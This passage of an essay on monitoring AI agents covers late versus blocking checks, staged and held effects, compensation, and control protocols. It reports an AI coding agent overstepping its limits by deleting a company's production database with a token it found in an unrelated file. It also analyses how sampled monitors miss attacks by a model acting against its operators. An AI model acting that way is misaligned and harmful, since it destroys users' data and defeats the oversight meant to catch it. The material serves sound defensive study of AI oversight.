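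A complete, ordered log would fix much of this. If the log included the starting state and the result of every call, a monitor could replay it to reconstruct the system's state at any moment, as long as the monitor interpreted each event the way the system did. Numbering the events would reveal gaps. After a gap, the monitor could reread the system's current state and treat its conclusions about the missing period as uncertain.

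It would help more if the system wrote the facts it had used into each event, such as the exact file, the socket's type or the current folder. The monitor would then not have to keep its own copy of those facts or reimplement the system's logic.

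## Making a late check binding by holding the effects

In the deletion example, the asynchronous monitor failed because `rm` was deleting the real files before the monitor returned a verdict. If `rm` had worked on a copy of the folder, and the system had applied the deletion to the original only after the monitor approved it, the agent could have continued without waiting. The verdict would still have taken 300 milliseconds, but a "deny" would have left all 1,000 files in place.

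Holding the effects is the main exception to the rule that a late verdict prevents nothing. The agent keeps working while the check runs, but the system delays the commit point until the check finishes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check agents, warns that analysing a completed run "cannot prevent harm during execution". That is true of actions that take effect as soon as the agent performs them, but if the system holds the effects, a check can block them even if it finishes after the agent has stopped.

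Holding an agent's effects until a late check finishes still requires a synchronous hook, but the hook runs before the effects are released instead of before the agent acts. It can block effects only if every effect passes through the release step and none is released when the check crashes.

### Speck: running ahead of the check

Operating system researchers built such a system for ordinary programs in 2008. Nightingale, Peek and colleagues (2008), in *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware*, wanted to use thorough security checks that can slow a program tenfold or more if it waits for them. Simply running the checks alongside the program would not have helped, because an attack is often very hard to undo once it has succeeded. Their system, Speck, is a set of changes to the Linux kernel. It works as follows:

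1. The program runs on one processor core without any check, and the kernel treats everything it does as provisional.
2. Every 25 to 50 milliseconds or so, Speck copies the program and starts the copy on another core. The copy repeats the next stretch of work with the security check built in, while the original runs ahead. Several copies can check different stretches at the same time.
3. The kernel records the result of each system call the original makes and gives the copy the same result. If the original read a certain time from the clock, the copy reads that time too.
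4. When the original changes a file or affects another process, the kernel logs how to undo the change. It also marks the file or process as dependent on the unfinished check, and the mark spreads to whatever they affect in turn.
5. The kernel buffers output to the screen and the network until the checks it depends on have passed.
6. If the program attempts something that the kernel can neither undo nor buffer, the program waits until all the earlier checks have passed.
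7. If a check fails, the kernel undoes the dependent changes and terminates the program. The buffered output never leaves.

The third step addresses the problem of mirrored state. Without the recorded results, a copy might act differently from the original, and the check would then examine actions the original never took.

Speck also blocks a provisional program at every system call except those its developers have explicitly allowed, so a call they forgot delays the program but does no damage. But the guarantee depends on the kernel. An attacker who could tamper with the recording or the undo logs would defeat it, as Anderson's first requirement implies.

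The length of the intervals is a compromise. Copying a program takes time, so very short intervals would waste most of the gain. With very long intervals, Speck is more likely to have started too few parallel checks by the time the program reaches an action that has to wait.

Nightingale and colleagues tested three checks on a four-core and an eight-core machine. Speck's speedups are relative to a program that waits for the same check each time.

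| Check | What it looks for | Four cores | Eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory search | A piece of sensitive data appearing in the program's memory | 4 times | 7.5 times |
| Virus scan | Known viruses in files the program has written | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Taint tracking | Untrusted data reaching an instruction that an attacker could exploit | 1.6 times | 2 times |

The memory search gains most because each check is independent. Virus scans are independent too, but they did worse on eight cores than on four, possibly because the cores competed for access to memory. Taint tracking follows untrusted data from one instruction to the next, so each check needs the results of all the earlier ones. The researchers had to split it into a parallel part and a sequential part. Likewise, an agent monitor that evaluates each tool call separately can check many at once, but one that needs the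 result of its previous check can't.

Even with these speedups, the parallel taint check slowed the video player on the eight-core machine from 175 decoded frames a second to about ten at most. The tests on that machine measured only parallel checking, because the software for undoing changes didn't run on its version of Linux. The researchers say this software typically adds overhead of a few percent or less, which they confirmed on the four-core machine.

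### HerQules: a record the program cannot take back

Speck needs undo logs because it lets a program continue past many system calls. *HerQules* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need them because it stops the program at each system call. It protects against attackers who exploit memory errors to make a program run code it shouldn't.

A compiler adds short messages to the program. One kind records a pointer that determines which code will run next, and another requests a check of that pointer before the program uses it. The program puts these messages in a queue and can't alter or erase them afterward. A verifier in a separate process reads the queue while the program continues. When the program makes a system call, the kernel pauses it until the verifier has processed every earlier message and found no violation.

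This is safe because the program sends the evidence before it takes the dangerous step. An attacker who then takes control can change anything in the program's memory but can't withdraw the evidence already sent. The attacker can forge the message that announces a system call, but the forgery joins the queue behind the evidence, so the verifier reads the evidence first. The announcement works like the marker proposed earlier for the email gate.

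Between system calls, a program can do little except change its own memory, which disappears when the kernel kills the program, so HerQules has nothing to roll back. HerQules also fails closed by default, because the kernel kills the program if the verifier stops unexpectedly. In one version, messages are numbered consecutively, so a lost message leaves a detectable gap and ends the program.

Chen and colleagues exclude policies meant to keep data secret, because data could leak before the verifier finishes its check. Killing the program afterward removes a corrupted pointer but can't undo a leak.

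The slowdown depends largely on how the program sends its messages. The table shows average speed on standard benchmarks, relative to the same programs without protection. An FPGA is a reconfigurable chip, here on an add-in card.

| Way of sending a message | Time per message | Can the program erase it? | Program speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system's message queue | 146 nanoseconds | No | 39%, measured |
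| Ordinary shared memory | 12 nanoseconds | Yes | Not suitable |
| Queue on an FPGA | 102 nanoseconds | No | 62%, measured |
| Proposed processor instruction | Under 2 nanoseconds | No | 87%, from a software model |

The last row describes a processor change that the researchers modelled but did not build. Their model imitates the instruction in ordinary software, without the protection against erasure. They expect real hardware to be somewhat faster than the model. A processor simulation on smaller inputs supports this, reaching 86% of normal speed compared with 78% for the model.

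These figures are for a faster version that protects some pointers only by hiding them. On a standard set of attacks, 954 succeeded without protection, 30 against this version and none against a stricter one, which ran at 55% of normal speed in the model. The researchers switched off the pause for the system call that launches programs so they could see whether the attacks had worked. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the verifier detects attacks than that the pause contains them.

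### How much waiting this saves an agent

Suppose an agent performs 100 actions that take 3 seconds each. Checking an action takes 5 seconds, and the checks can run in parallel. Four of the actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible, and the system can undo or hold the other 96.

Without checks, the agent takes 300 seconds. Waiting for a verdict before every action adds 100 × 5 = 500 seconds.

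If the system waits only at the four irreversible actions, it pauses at each for the 5 seconds needed to check that action, which adds 20 seconds in total. Checks on earlier actions started sooner, so they finish by the end of the pause. At the end of the run, the system may wait up to 5 more seconds for the last check before it releases the remaining effects.

| When the agent waits | Total time |
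|---|---|
| Never | 300 seconds |
| Before every action | 800 seconds |
| Before 4 irreversible actions, then for the final release | 320 to 325 seconds |
| Before 40 irreversible actions, then for the final release | 500 to 505 seconds |

The saving requires enough checking capacity. A new check starts every 3 seconds and takes 5 seconds, so two checkers have to work at once. With only one, the checks alone would take 500 seconds, and the agent would have to wait for the backlog to clear at each irreversible action. A large team of agents sharing one monitor could easily create such a backlog.

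It also depends on the 96 other actions being as harmless as they look. If ten of them have effects that the system can't hold, a bad one may do damage before its check finishes. Wasted work matters much less in this example, because the agent is at most partway through the next action when a check fails.

An operator can build a simple version from existing parts. A coding agent works in a copy of a project, without network access, and an asynchronous hook sends each edit to a monitor. No hook inside the copy has to block anything, because a separate program that the agent can't control waits until the agent has finished and the monitor has approved every edit, and then publishes exactly those edits.

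*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on which actions should wait for review. It describes SpecAgent, in which a small model performs a task and a much larger one reviews its work. The small model runs lookups immediately but stops at the first action that would change data. The larger model then reviews the current batch of steps, including that action, before the action can run. A full batch of only lookups goes through without review.

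On 114 retail customer-service tasks, SpecAgent succeeded 87.7% of the time and took 88 seconds on average, compared with 88.6% and 162 seconds for the large model working alone. Two stricter versions, one that reviewed every batch of lookups and one that held each reply to the customer, took 2.5 to 3 times as long as the standard version and completed fewer tasks.

SpecAgent is designed to save time, and the way it sorts actions would be too loose for a safety monitor. It lets replies to customers go out without review, even though they can't be taken back. It treats lookups as harmless because they leave the task's data unchanged, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an outside service may keep traces of them. A lookup may itself violate a secrecy policy, since a search query sent to another company contains whatever text the agent put in it.

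### Staged tool use

Several recent systems bring Speck's approach to agents by *staging* tool calls, preparing their effects without letting them take hold. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places a layer between the agent and its tools. This layer puts file changes in a "shadow" version of the workspace, where only the agent can see them, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes and the outbox together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

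Cordon runs shell commands in a temporary copy of the working folder, with network access blocked by default. It lets each command finish in the copy and then lists every file the command deleted, so it doesn't have to predict the effects from the command's text, as some hooks do. In one test case, a cleanup command stays inside the folder where the agent may work, so a sandbox would permit it. Cordon finds that the command deleted more files than the policy allows and discards the deletions before they reach the real folder.

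Checking a whole task also reveals problematic combinations of calls that can't be seen in any single call. An agent investigating an outage may read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message could contain the password in some form. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the message back to the log.

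The researchers tested 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect.

| Protection | Stopped in time | Detected too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Methods modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In the five late detections, the monitors correctly flagged the violation, but only after its effect had been released. The same check at the release point would have been enforcement, because it would have blocked the effect.

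The perfect score calls for some caution because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, and compared it with simplified versions of other defences instead of complete products. Cordon did not lower task completion in two benchmarks of ordinary work. An agent completed 90.0% of tasks in a customer-service benchmark with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and completed all the tasks in a subset of a command-line benchmark either way.

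On the risky workflows, the average time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when someone approved every request. It fell to 23.6 seconds when risky requests were refused, because those tasks ended early. Discarding staged changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent's work could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences unless the researchers also ran a cleanup command, and three of the 15 trials failed even with that command.

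Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts effects into three main groups. It delays effects that it can buffer, such as local file changes. It lets reversible outside actions, such as refundable bookings, happen immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the whole task is ready to commit. The agent receives a notice that its email is queued and keeps working.

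The researchers tested the gate with tasks that prepared an email and then had to stop, for example because a tool failed or a check vetoed the result. None of these emails should have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the wrong class for email | 300 |

In a matching set of tasks that succeeded, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything. Two older techniques also let no wrong emails through, once the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Holding the message is evidently what stops wrong emails, and it can be done in more than one way.

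The gate depends on correct labels. In the last row, email had the wrong class, so the gate never ran. Atomix relies on developers to classify each tool correctly, and it handles only calls that go through its own adapters. Cordon refuses some tools whose effects it can't determine, but for others it only records that they went outside its control. Refusing such tools is the better choice for an operator who needs enforcement.

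Carrying out guessed actions without isolating them can be worse than not guessing. *Speculative Actions* (2025) speeds up agents by guessing their next steps and carrying them out early. The paper says this must be limited to cases where a wrong guess can be reversed, and gives deleting records and placing orders as examples where it would do harm. When Wang and colleagues adapted the published code to their retail tasks, the guessed tool calls ran in the live environment without that restriction. The success rate was 48.5%, compared with 88.6% for the large model alone. They think the unrestricted calls plausibly explain part of the drop but did not investigate further. *AOSpec* (2026) avoids the problem by running guessed actions in isolated copies of the environment. It uses a result only if the agent then asks for the same action and the original environment hasn't changed.

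### Effects that nobody can hold

All these systems work best on things the operator controls. They can hold a file change, a local database write or an outgoing message until the check finishes. But an outside service usually has no provisional mode, and the agent often needs its answer before it can continue.

| Action | Can the system hold it? | What the agent has in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
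| Change a file in its workspace | Yes, in a copy | The changed copy |
| Send an email | Yes, until it leaves the outbox | A notice that it is waiting, but no reply |
| Make a payment | Yes, until the request reaches the bank | No receipt |
| Book a hotel room | Only by doing without the hotel's confirmation | No certainty that the room is available |
| Look something up on an outside website | No, if the next step needs the answer | The answer, after the request has left |

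The limit in the email row is similar to the one Ligatti and colleagues described. Once the agent needs the recipient's reply, holding the message has no advantage over an ordinary synchronous check. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email might need a reply at almost every step.

Atomix makes a refundable booking immediately, instead of holding it, because the agent needs the real confirmation. The hotel therefore sees the booking before any verdict and may charge a fee for cancelling it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents so that a failed task's effects are either rolled back "or compensated for". These outcomes differ for enforcement because discarding a staged file keeps the change from ever taking effect outside the copy, while cancelling a booking compensates for a forbidden action that has already happened.

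Holding an effect also lengthens the gap between check and use. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot after reading that it has passed validation. The snapshot's version number may change before the promotion commits, either because of a routine audit update, which leaves the plan sound, or because of a failed validation, which makes it unsafe. A check that compares only version numbers will stop the agent in both cases. At release, the gate should therefore test the condition that matters, which here is whether the snapshot is still valid.

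Even a correct verdict at the gate can't guarantee that several irreversible actions will either all happen or all not happen. Suppose a task ends with a payment to a supplier and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. Both wait at the gate until the monitor approves them. The system sends the payment, but the email fails. If the system had sent the email first and the payment had failed, the supplier would have been told to expect money that wasn't coming. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this. The bank and the email provider would both have to support a protocol in which each prepares its action and neither completes it until both are ready, and ordinary email and most web services have no such protocol. Atomix retries the failed action a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which did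 not.

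## What a verdict can do after the action

A "deny" verdict can't block a payment that the supplier has already received. The operator can still stop the agent, withdraw its credentials (the passwords and access tokens that let it use other services), compensate for what it did, and keep evidence.

| Response | What it affects | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Its later tool calls | Finished actions, and jobs it has handed to other programs |
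| Withdraw credentials | Later requests that use them, from any program | Finished actions, and access through other credentials |
| Compensate | Effects that someone can reverse or offset | Effects that nobody can reverse |
| Keep evidence | What people can find out afterwards | Every effect |

Suppose an agent has started a background script that copies customer records to an outside server. Stopping the agent does not stop the script, which keeps running with a valid token. The operator also needs to withdraw the token, so that the script fails at its next request for records. Withdrawing the token alone would leave the agent able to use its other tools.

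The order of the steps matters too. Cancelling a hotel booking may require the token that the operator has just revoked, so recovery should use a separate credential that the agent never holds. Wiping the agent's workspace before anyone has copied it destroys evidence.

Some agents also keep memory between sessions, and a false instruction stored there can cause the same mistake after a restart. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect, such as a payment. It calls rollback the rarest capability in these systems and finds rollback of outside effects rarer still.

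### How much happens before the stop

A simple estimate shows how much an agent can do before a late verdict stops it:

further actions ≈ action rate × (verdict delay + stopping delay)

The verdict delay is the time from the violating action to the monitor's decision, and the stopping delay is the time from that decision until the agent has stopped. Suppose an agent acts once every 3 seconds, the monitor takes 50 seconds to decide, and stopping the agent takes another 10. The total delay is 60 seconds, so the agent takes about 20 further actions, many of which may be harmless. This count excludes the violating action, which happens even if both delays are zero.

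If a monitor checks actions more slowly than the agent takes them, its verdicts come later and later. Suppose each check takes 4 seconds, the monitor does one at a time, and the agent takes 1,200 actions an hour. After an hour the monitor has completed only 900 checks, so a violation at that point waits behind 300 other actions. Its verdict comes about 20 minutes later, after the agent has taken some 400 more actions. An operator should therefore measure the delay when the agent is busiest.

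The benefit of stopping an agent faster depends on the harm. The table compares an agent that copies 500 customer records per action, from a total of 100,000, with one that deletes a database in a single call. Both agents act every 3 seconds.

| Total delay | Records copied | Databases deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1 |
| 6 seconds | 1,500 | 1 |
| 60 seconds | 10,500 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 100,000 | 1 |

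Cutting the delay from 60 seconds to 6 would protect 9,000 people's records, but it would make no difference to the database.

A single tool call can also cause harm that builds up over time, as `rm` did in the deletion example. TechRadar's headline *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code. If the files were deleted at an even pace, a stop after 60 seconds would have saved about 20,000 of them. In such a case the operator should count files deleted per second, because there may be only one tool call.

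### Returning to the point of the violation

Payment companies had to deal with late verdicts long before AI agents did. Colombo, Pace and Abela (2010), in *Compensation-Aware Runtime Monitoring*, let the system run ahead of its monitor and then compensate for what it did in the meantime. Colombo and Pace (2012), in *Programming Compensations for System-Monitor Synchronisation*, illustrate this with six events, *a* to *f*:

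1. The system carries out all six events, which wait in a buffer for the monitor.
2. The monitor finds nothing wrong with *a*, *b* and *c*, then reads *d* and detects a violation.
3. The system stops. Events *e* and *f* are still in the buffer, so they must have happened after *d*.
4. The system compensates for *f* and then for *e*. It works backwards because a later action may depend on an earlier one.
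5. The system is back in the state it was in just after *d*, and someone can now deal with *d* itself.

Colombo and colleagues prove that this matches synchronous monitoring if every compensation is perfect, meaning that an action followed by its compensation is the same as no action. The whole run is *a b c d e f f̄ ē*, where a bar marks the compensation for an action. The pair *f f̄* cancels, then *e ē* cancels, leaving *a b c d*.

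The violating event *d* is still in that result. It also happens under a synchronous monitor, which in their model moves in step with the system and halts it after a violating step. The proof therefore shows that a late monitor can do as well as one that interrupts immediately, but neither prevents the violation. *Safer asynchronous runtime monitoring using compensations* (2012), the journal version, likewise describes in its abstract restoring the state "just after the anomaly had occurred". Actions that the system takes between the verdict and the stop also enter the buffer, so perfect compensation would reverse all 20 further actions in the earlier estimate and leave only the first.

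Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that perfect compensations are rare. In their example, someone withdraws cash from a machine, and the compensation returns the money minus bank charges.

### The Entropay case study

Colombo and colleagues applied the design to Entropay, an online service whose users loaded money from a bank account or credit card and spent it with prepaid cards. Entropay's software already included compensations. Each rule applied to one user or card at a time, so the monitor could have the system stop one user's operations without stopping anyone else's.

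| Type of rule | Example of a violation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | A user transfers money without having logged in | Stop the user's operations and reverse the transfer |
| Real time | An account stays active after more than six months without use | Reverse later actions and freeze the account |
| Rights | A user makes a transaction without the necessary rights | Reverse the transaction |
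| Amounts | A user exceeds a limit on money or number of transactions | Reverse the excess |

The researchers ran the monitor on a database of 300,000 users and about a million cards. It found missing logs, users in the wrong state (for example, active when the system should have frozen them), and users who had spent more than their limit. The missing logs also hinder recovery, because the monitor can't request compensation for an action it has no record of.

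The monitor worked only from log entries, because security concerns ruled out running it synchronously. It identified which actions to reverse, and an operator or Entropay's own error handling could then take over. Colombo and colleagues don't report how many violations they found, how late the verdicts came or how completely any reversal restored an account. The study is good evidence that a monitor can detect violations and work out reversals at this scale, but weak evidence that the reversals repair the harm.

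The monitor was a version of a tool called Larva, which also shows little sign of lasting industrial use. *Runtime Verification using Larva* (Colombo and Pace, 2017) reviews eight later case studies from other fields. Larva stayed in industrial use after only one of them, which profiled how people used a web interface.

### Switching between waiting and running ahead

Colombo and colleagues also let a system switch between synchronous and asynchronous monitoring during a run. A manager between the system and the monitor controls whether the system waits for each verdict. Switching to asynchronous is immediate. To switch back, the manager has to hold the system until the monitor has emptied the buffer. They prove that switching doesn't alter the outcome, again assuming perfect compensations, but in 2010 they had not yet implemented the switch back to synchronous monitoring.

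The simplest trigger for switching between synchronous and asynchronous monitoring is load, so that the monitor falls behind only at busy times. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the switch could also depend on how much money is involved and how trusted the parties are. Colombo and Pace propose monitoring high-risk users synchronously and checking most of the others when computers would otherwise be idle.

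An operator could treat an agent the same way, letting it run ahead of the checks while it reads documents and making it wait for the checks to finish once it opens a payment tool. If 20 events are in the buffer at that point and each takes 2 seconds to check, the agent pauses for 40 seconds.

The trigger for switching to synchronous mode has to be something the system knows before the risky action, such as which tool the agent has opened. If the switch depends on the monitor flagging suspicious behavior, it will happen only after the monitor has caught up. The operator also needs a stricter synchronous mode than the one in the 2010 model, with a hook that pauses the agent before the payment goes out.

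### When compensation fails

If an agent posts a password publicly, the operator can change it so that the leaked one no longer works. This doesn't undo anything someone did with the password in the meantime, and a leaked medical history can't be changed at all. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a common format for tools to declare how far their actions can be reversed, and it treats disclosure explicitly, partly because of these limits.

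By the time a verdict arrives, third parties may have already acted, which can change how an action is undone. *Monitor-Oriented Compensation Programming Through Compensating Automata* (Colombo and Pace, 2013) uses the example of an online order. Before the goods leave, the seller can cancel the transport. Once they are on their way, the seller has to have them shipped back instead. The return can fail too, for instance if the goods don't pass inspection, so a compensation may need a compensation of its own. The refund has to wait until the seller knows whether the transport company will charge for cancelling. Some steps, such as sending a quotation, may have no compensation.

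Reversal steps can be missing or faulty. In the original Entropay design, the system carried out these steps, and Colombo and Pace warn that the extra code can introduce bugs. The right reversal also depends on circumstances. For example, the customer would normally pay the bank's fee for reversing a transfer, but the company should pay it if the transfer was part of a promotional offer.

According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system has a language model write the steps for reversing an agent's actions when it plans the task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) rejects this approach because it is expensive and the model may invent answers. In RAC, each tool's definition pairs an action with its reversal, and after a failure the system uses a transaction log to run the reversals in reverse order. This makes recovery more predictable, but somebody still has to supply a reversal that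 works. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the Planarian system has the same limitation. It records a reversal for each remote change, and it depends on those reversals existing and succeeding.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later part, but can only partly reverse changes outside it. This mismatch can cause new errors. For example, if an operator restores an agent to a point before a payment, the agent may request the payment again in slightly different words, and the bank's server may treat the request as new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a remedy called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects so that a restored agent either reuses the earlier result or explicitly starts a separate branch.

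POLAR runs a synchronous check: before a call runs, it looks for a way to reverse the call, and rejects the call if it isn't reversible enough.

Compensation can be useful even when the monitor is never late. Colombo and Pace point out that a fraud may become recognisable only at the third suspicious transfer. A synchronous monitor would therefore correctly allow the first two. Once the monitor detects the pattern, the system can reverse those two as well.

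### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, lost its main database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete the company's live data.

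| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The deletion takes nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly on X |
| More than 30 hours later | Railway can't yet tell Crane whether recovery is possible |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

In the meantime, PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), a report for ABC News. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware.

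Stopping the agent would have achieved little here, because its first harmful action did all the damage. Withdrawing the credentials that PocketOS had given the agent for its task would not have disabled the token it found in the file. Crane raised the alarm within 10 minutes, so slow detection was not the main problem. The restoration itself was also quick. Most of the two days went on finding out whether a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. Even a complete restoration could not undo the disruption to the rental businesses that Saturday.

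The copy existed partly by luck, at least from PocketOS's point of view. The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps offsite backups in case of disasters such as hardware failure, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026).

Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but requests from a program, like the agent's, deleted them immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had been deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, that such deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

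After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including deletions of backups. A deletion is now final only when the delay ends, so even a slow monitor, or a person reading a log the next morning, can prevent the loss.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab said narrower tokens were available, but the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens that it doesn't store on the user's disk, which would leave less for an agent to find.

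### What records are good for

Railway's server treated the deletion like any other authenticated request, so its log might identify the token without showing that an agent had used it, or why. An investigator would also need the agent's log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that this log include the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning and planned actions, and its final outputs, and that other components have separate logs. The agent's log could show which file the token came from and what the agent had read just before.

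Operators have to collect this evidence as the agent works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes a way to report agent security incidents, warns that manipulated context may exist only before or during the run. Asking the agent later is a poor substitute. The PocketOS agent wrote Crane a confession listing the rules it had broken, but a model produces such text in response to the question, and the text may not match what led to the action.

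Records also help to settle who was responsible. In the PocketOS case, that means establishing who created the token, what the provider told that person about its powers, and which safeguards were switched on. Records can contain personal data, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests sharing redacted versions in incident reports and fuller ones if investigators need them. It also suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

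Compensation also requires records. According to *Always-On Agents*, a system has to record which stored facts led to each action when it takes that action. Otherwise, when one of those facts turns out to be false, nobody can tell which decisions to repair.

A verdict that arrives after the action may be most useful for writing better synchronous checks. Suppose an operator wants a person to approve every call that deletes a storage volume. Testing the rule on last month's log of 60,000 calls might show that it would have stopped 12, few enough for someone to review. The log can't show what the agent would have tried after a refusal, as Ray's experiments with a gate made clear. But it provides the action rate and the delays for the exposure estimate.

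Compensation can destroy records. In one example, a user suspected of fraud has loaded money onto a card, and Colombo and Pace recommend freezing the card instead of reversing the load, because investigators may need the money as evidence.

### Separate duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act treats recording and stopping as separate duties for high-risk AI systems, so a provider can't meet the second with logs alone. Article 12 requires that such a system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives the minimum period for keeping those logs as six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can, where appropriate, bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

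Neither duty applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

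Whether these rules cover an agent depends mainly on its use, so a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a database. Article 14 sets no time limit for halting a covered system after a harmful action.

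## What this means for oversight that assumes intervention comes before harm

Some plans for overseeing AI agents depend on judging an action before it takes effect. Control protocols are sets of rules for monitoring and restricting an agent that might act against its operators' wishes. In many of these protocols, a monitor scores each action for suspicion, and the system blocks a suspicious action, alters it or sends it to a person before it can proceed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a general review of AI risks, warns that because agents act with more autonomy, people will find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

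Such a scheme must meet the same conditions as any other gate, and the table lists four of them as questions. If any answer is no, the operator can't claim prevention in general, but a weaker claim may still hold.

| Question answered "no" | What the operator may still claim | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action wait? | After a violation that the monitor recognises, the agent takes at most a stated number of further actions | Firm limits on the agent's speed, the verdict delay and the stopping delay |
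| Does a failed check block? | The gate stops the violations it recognises while it is working | How often it fails, and whether the agent can cause a failure |
| Is the thing checked the thing executed? | The gate stops requests that are already harmful when it checks them | What can change during the wait, and what actually ran |
| Are all routes covered? | The gate stops the violations it recognises on the routes it covers | Which other routes exist, and which of them leave a record |

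Even with four yeses, a gate stops only what its monitor recognises as harmful.

### The chance of detection

If nothing limits the delay, the operator can claim only a chance of detection. Let *s* be the share of actions a monitor reviews and *r* the share of violations it recognises among the actions it reviews. If detections are independent, the chance that it detects at least one of *k* violations is 1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*. The table uses an assumed *r* of 90%.

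| Share of actions reviewed | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 23% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 16% |

Anthropic used sampling rates of 25% and 0.2% for different parts of its internal traffic, according to its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The figures for repeated violations are optimistic if the monitor has a blind spot, because it may miss the same kind of violation every time.

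The risk update also relies on the claim that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would give reviewers several chances to notice. Suppose a model has many good opportunities and decides independently at each one whether to attack. The chance that it attacks exactly once is then at most about 37%.

That 63% combines the 37% of cases with no attack and the 26% with two or more. Among cases with any attack, 58% have only one, and that share is higher if the model attacks more rarely. The calculation shows that exactly one attack is less likely than not, but not that an attacker would probably try again. Anthropic makes an exception for cases where a first successful attack makes later ones less likely, for example by changing the model's weights.

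### Three kinds of harm

An operator can match the response to the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Example | Suitable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible in a single step | Sending a password to an outsider | Block before the action | A verdict one second late can't recall the password |
| Cumulative | Copying customer records a few hundred at a time | Interrupt quickly | Each second saved protects more records |
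| Reversible | Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | Review later | Someone can restore the file |

OpenAI and Anthropic sort actions in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, low-risk everyday actions should run without interruption and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model replaces the person who approves the agent's actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files, run without this check. So do edits inside the project folder, because people can review them later through version control. The second model checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project before they run.

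The same command can belong to different classes at different times. `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last committed version. If the agent has committed all its work, the command destroys nothing, but otherwise it may delete hours of changes. Auto mode's checker therefore receives the project's current status before such a command runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

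Auto mode treats sending code or secrets to an outside destination as a harm that must never start. The checker is designed never to approve it, so a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### The case for reviewing afterwards

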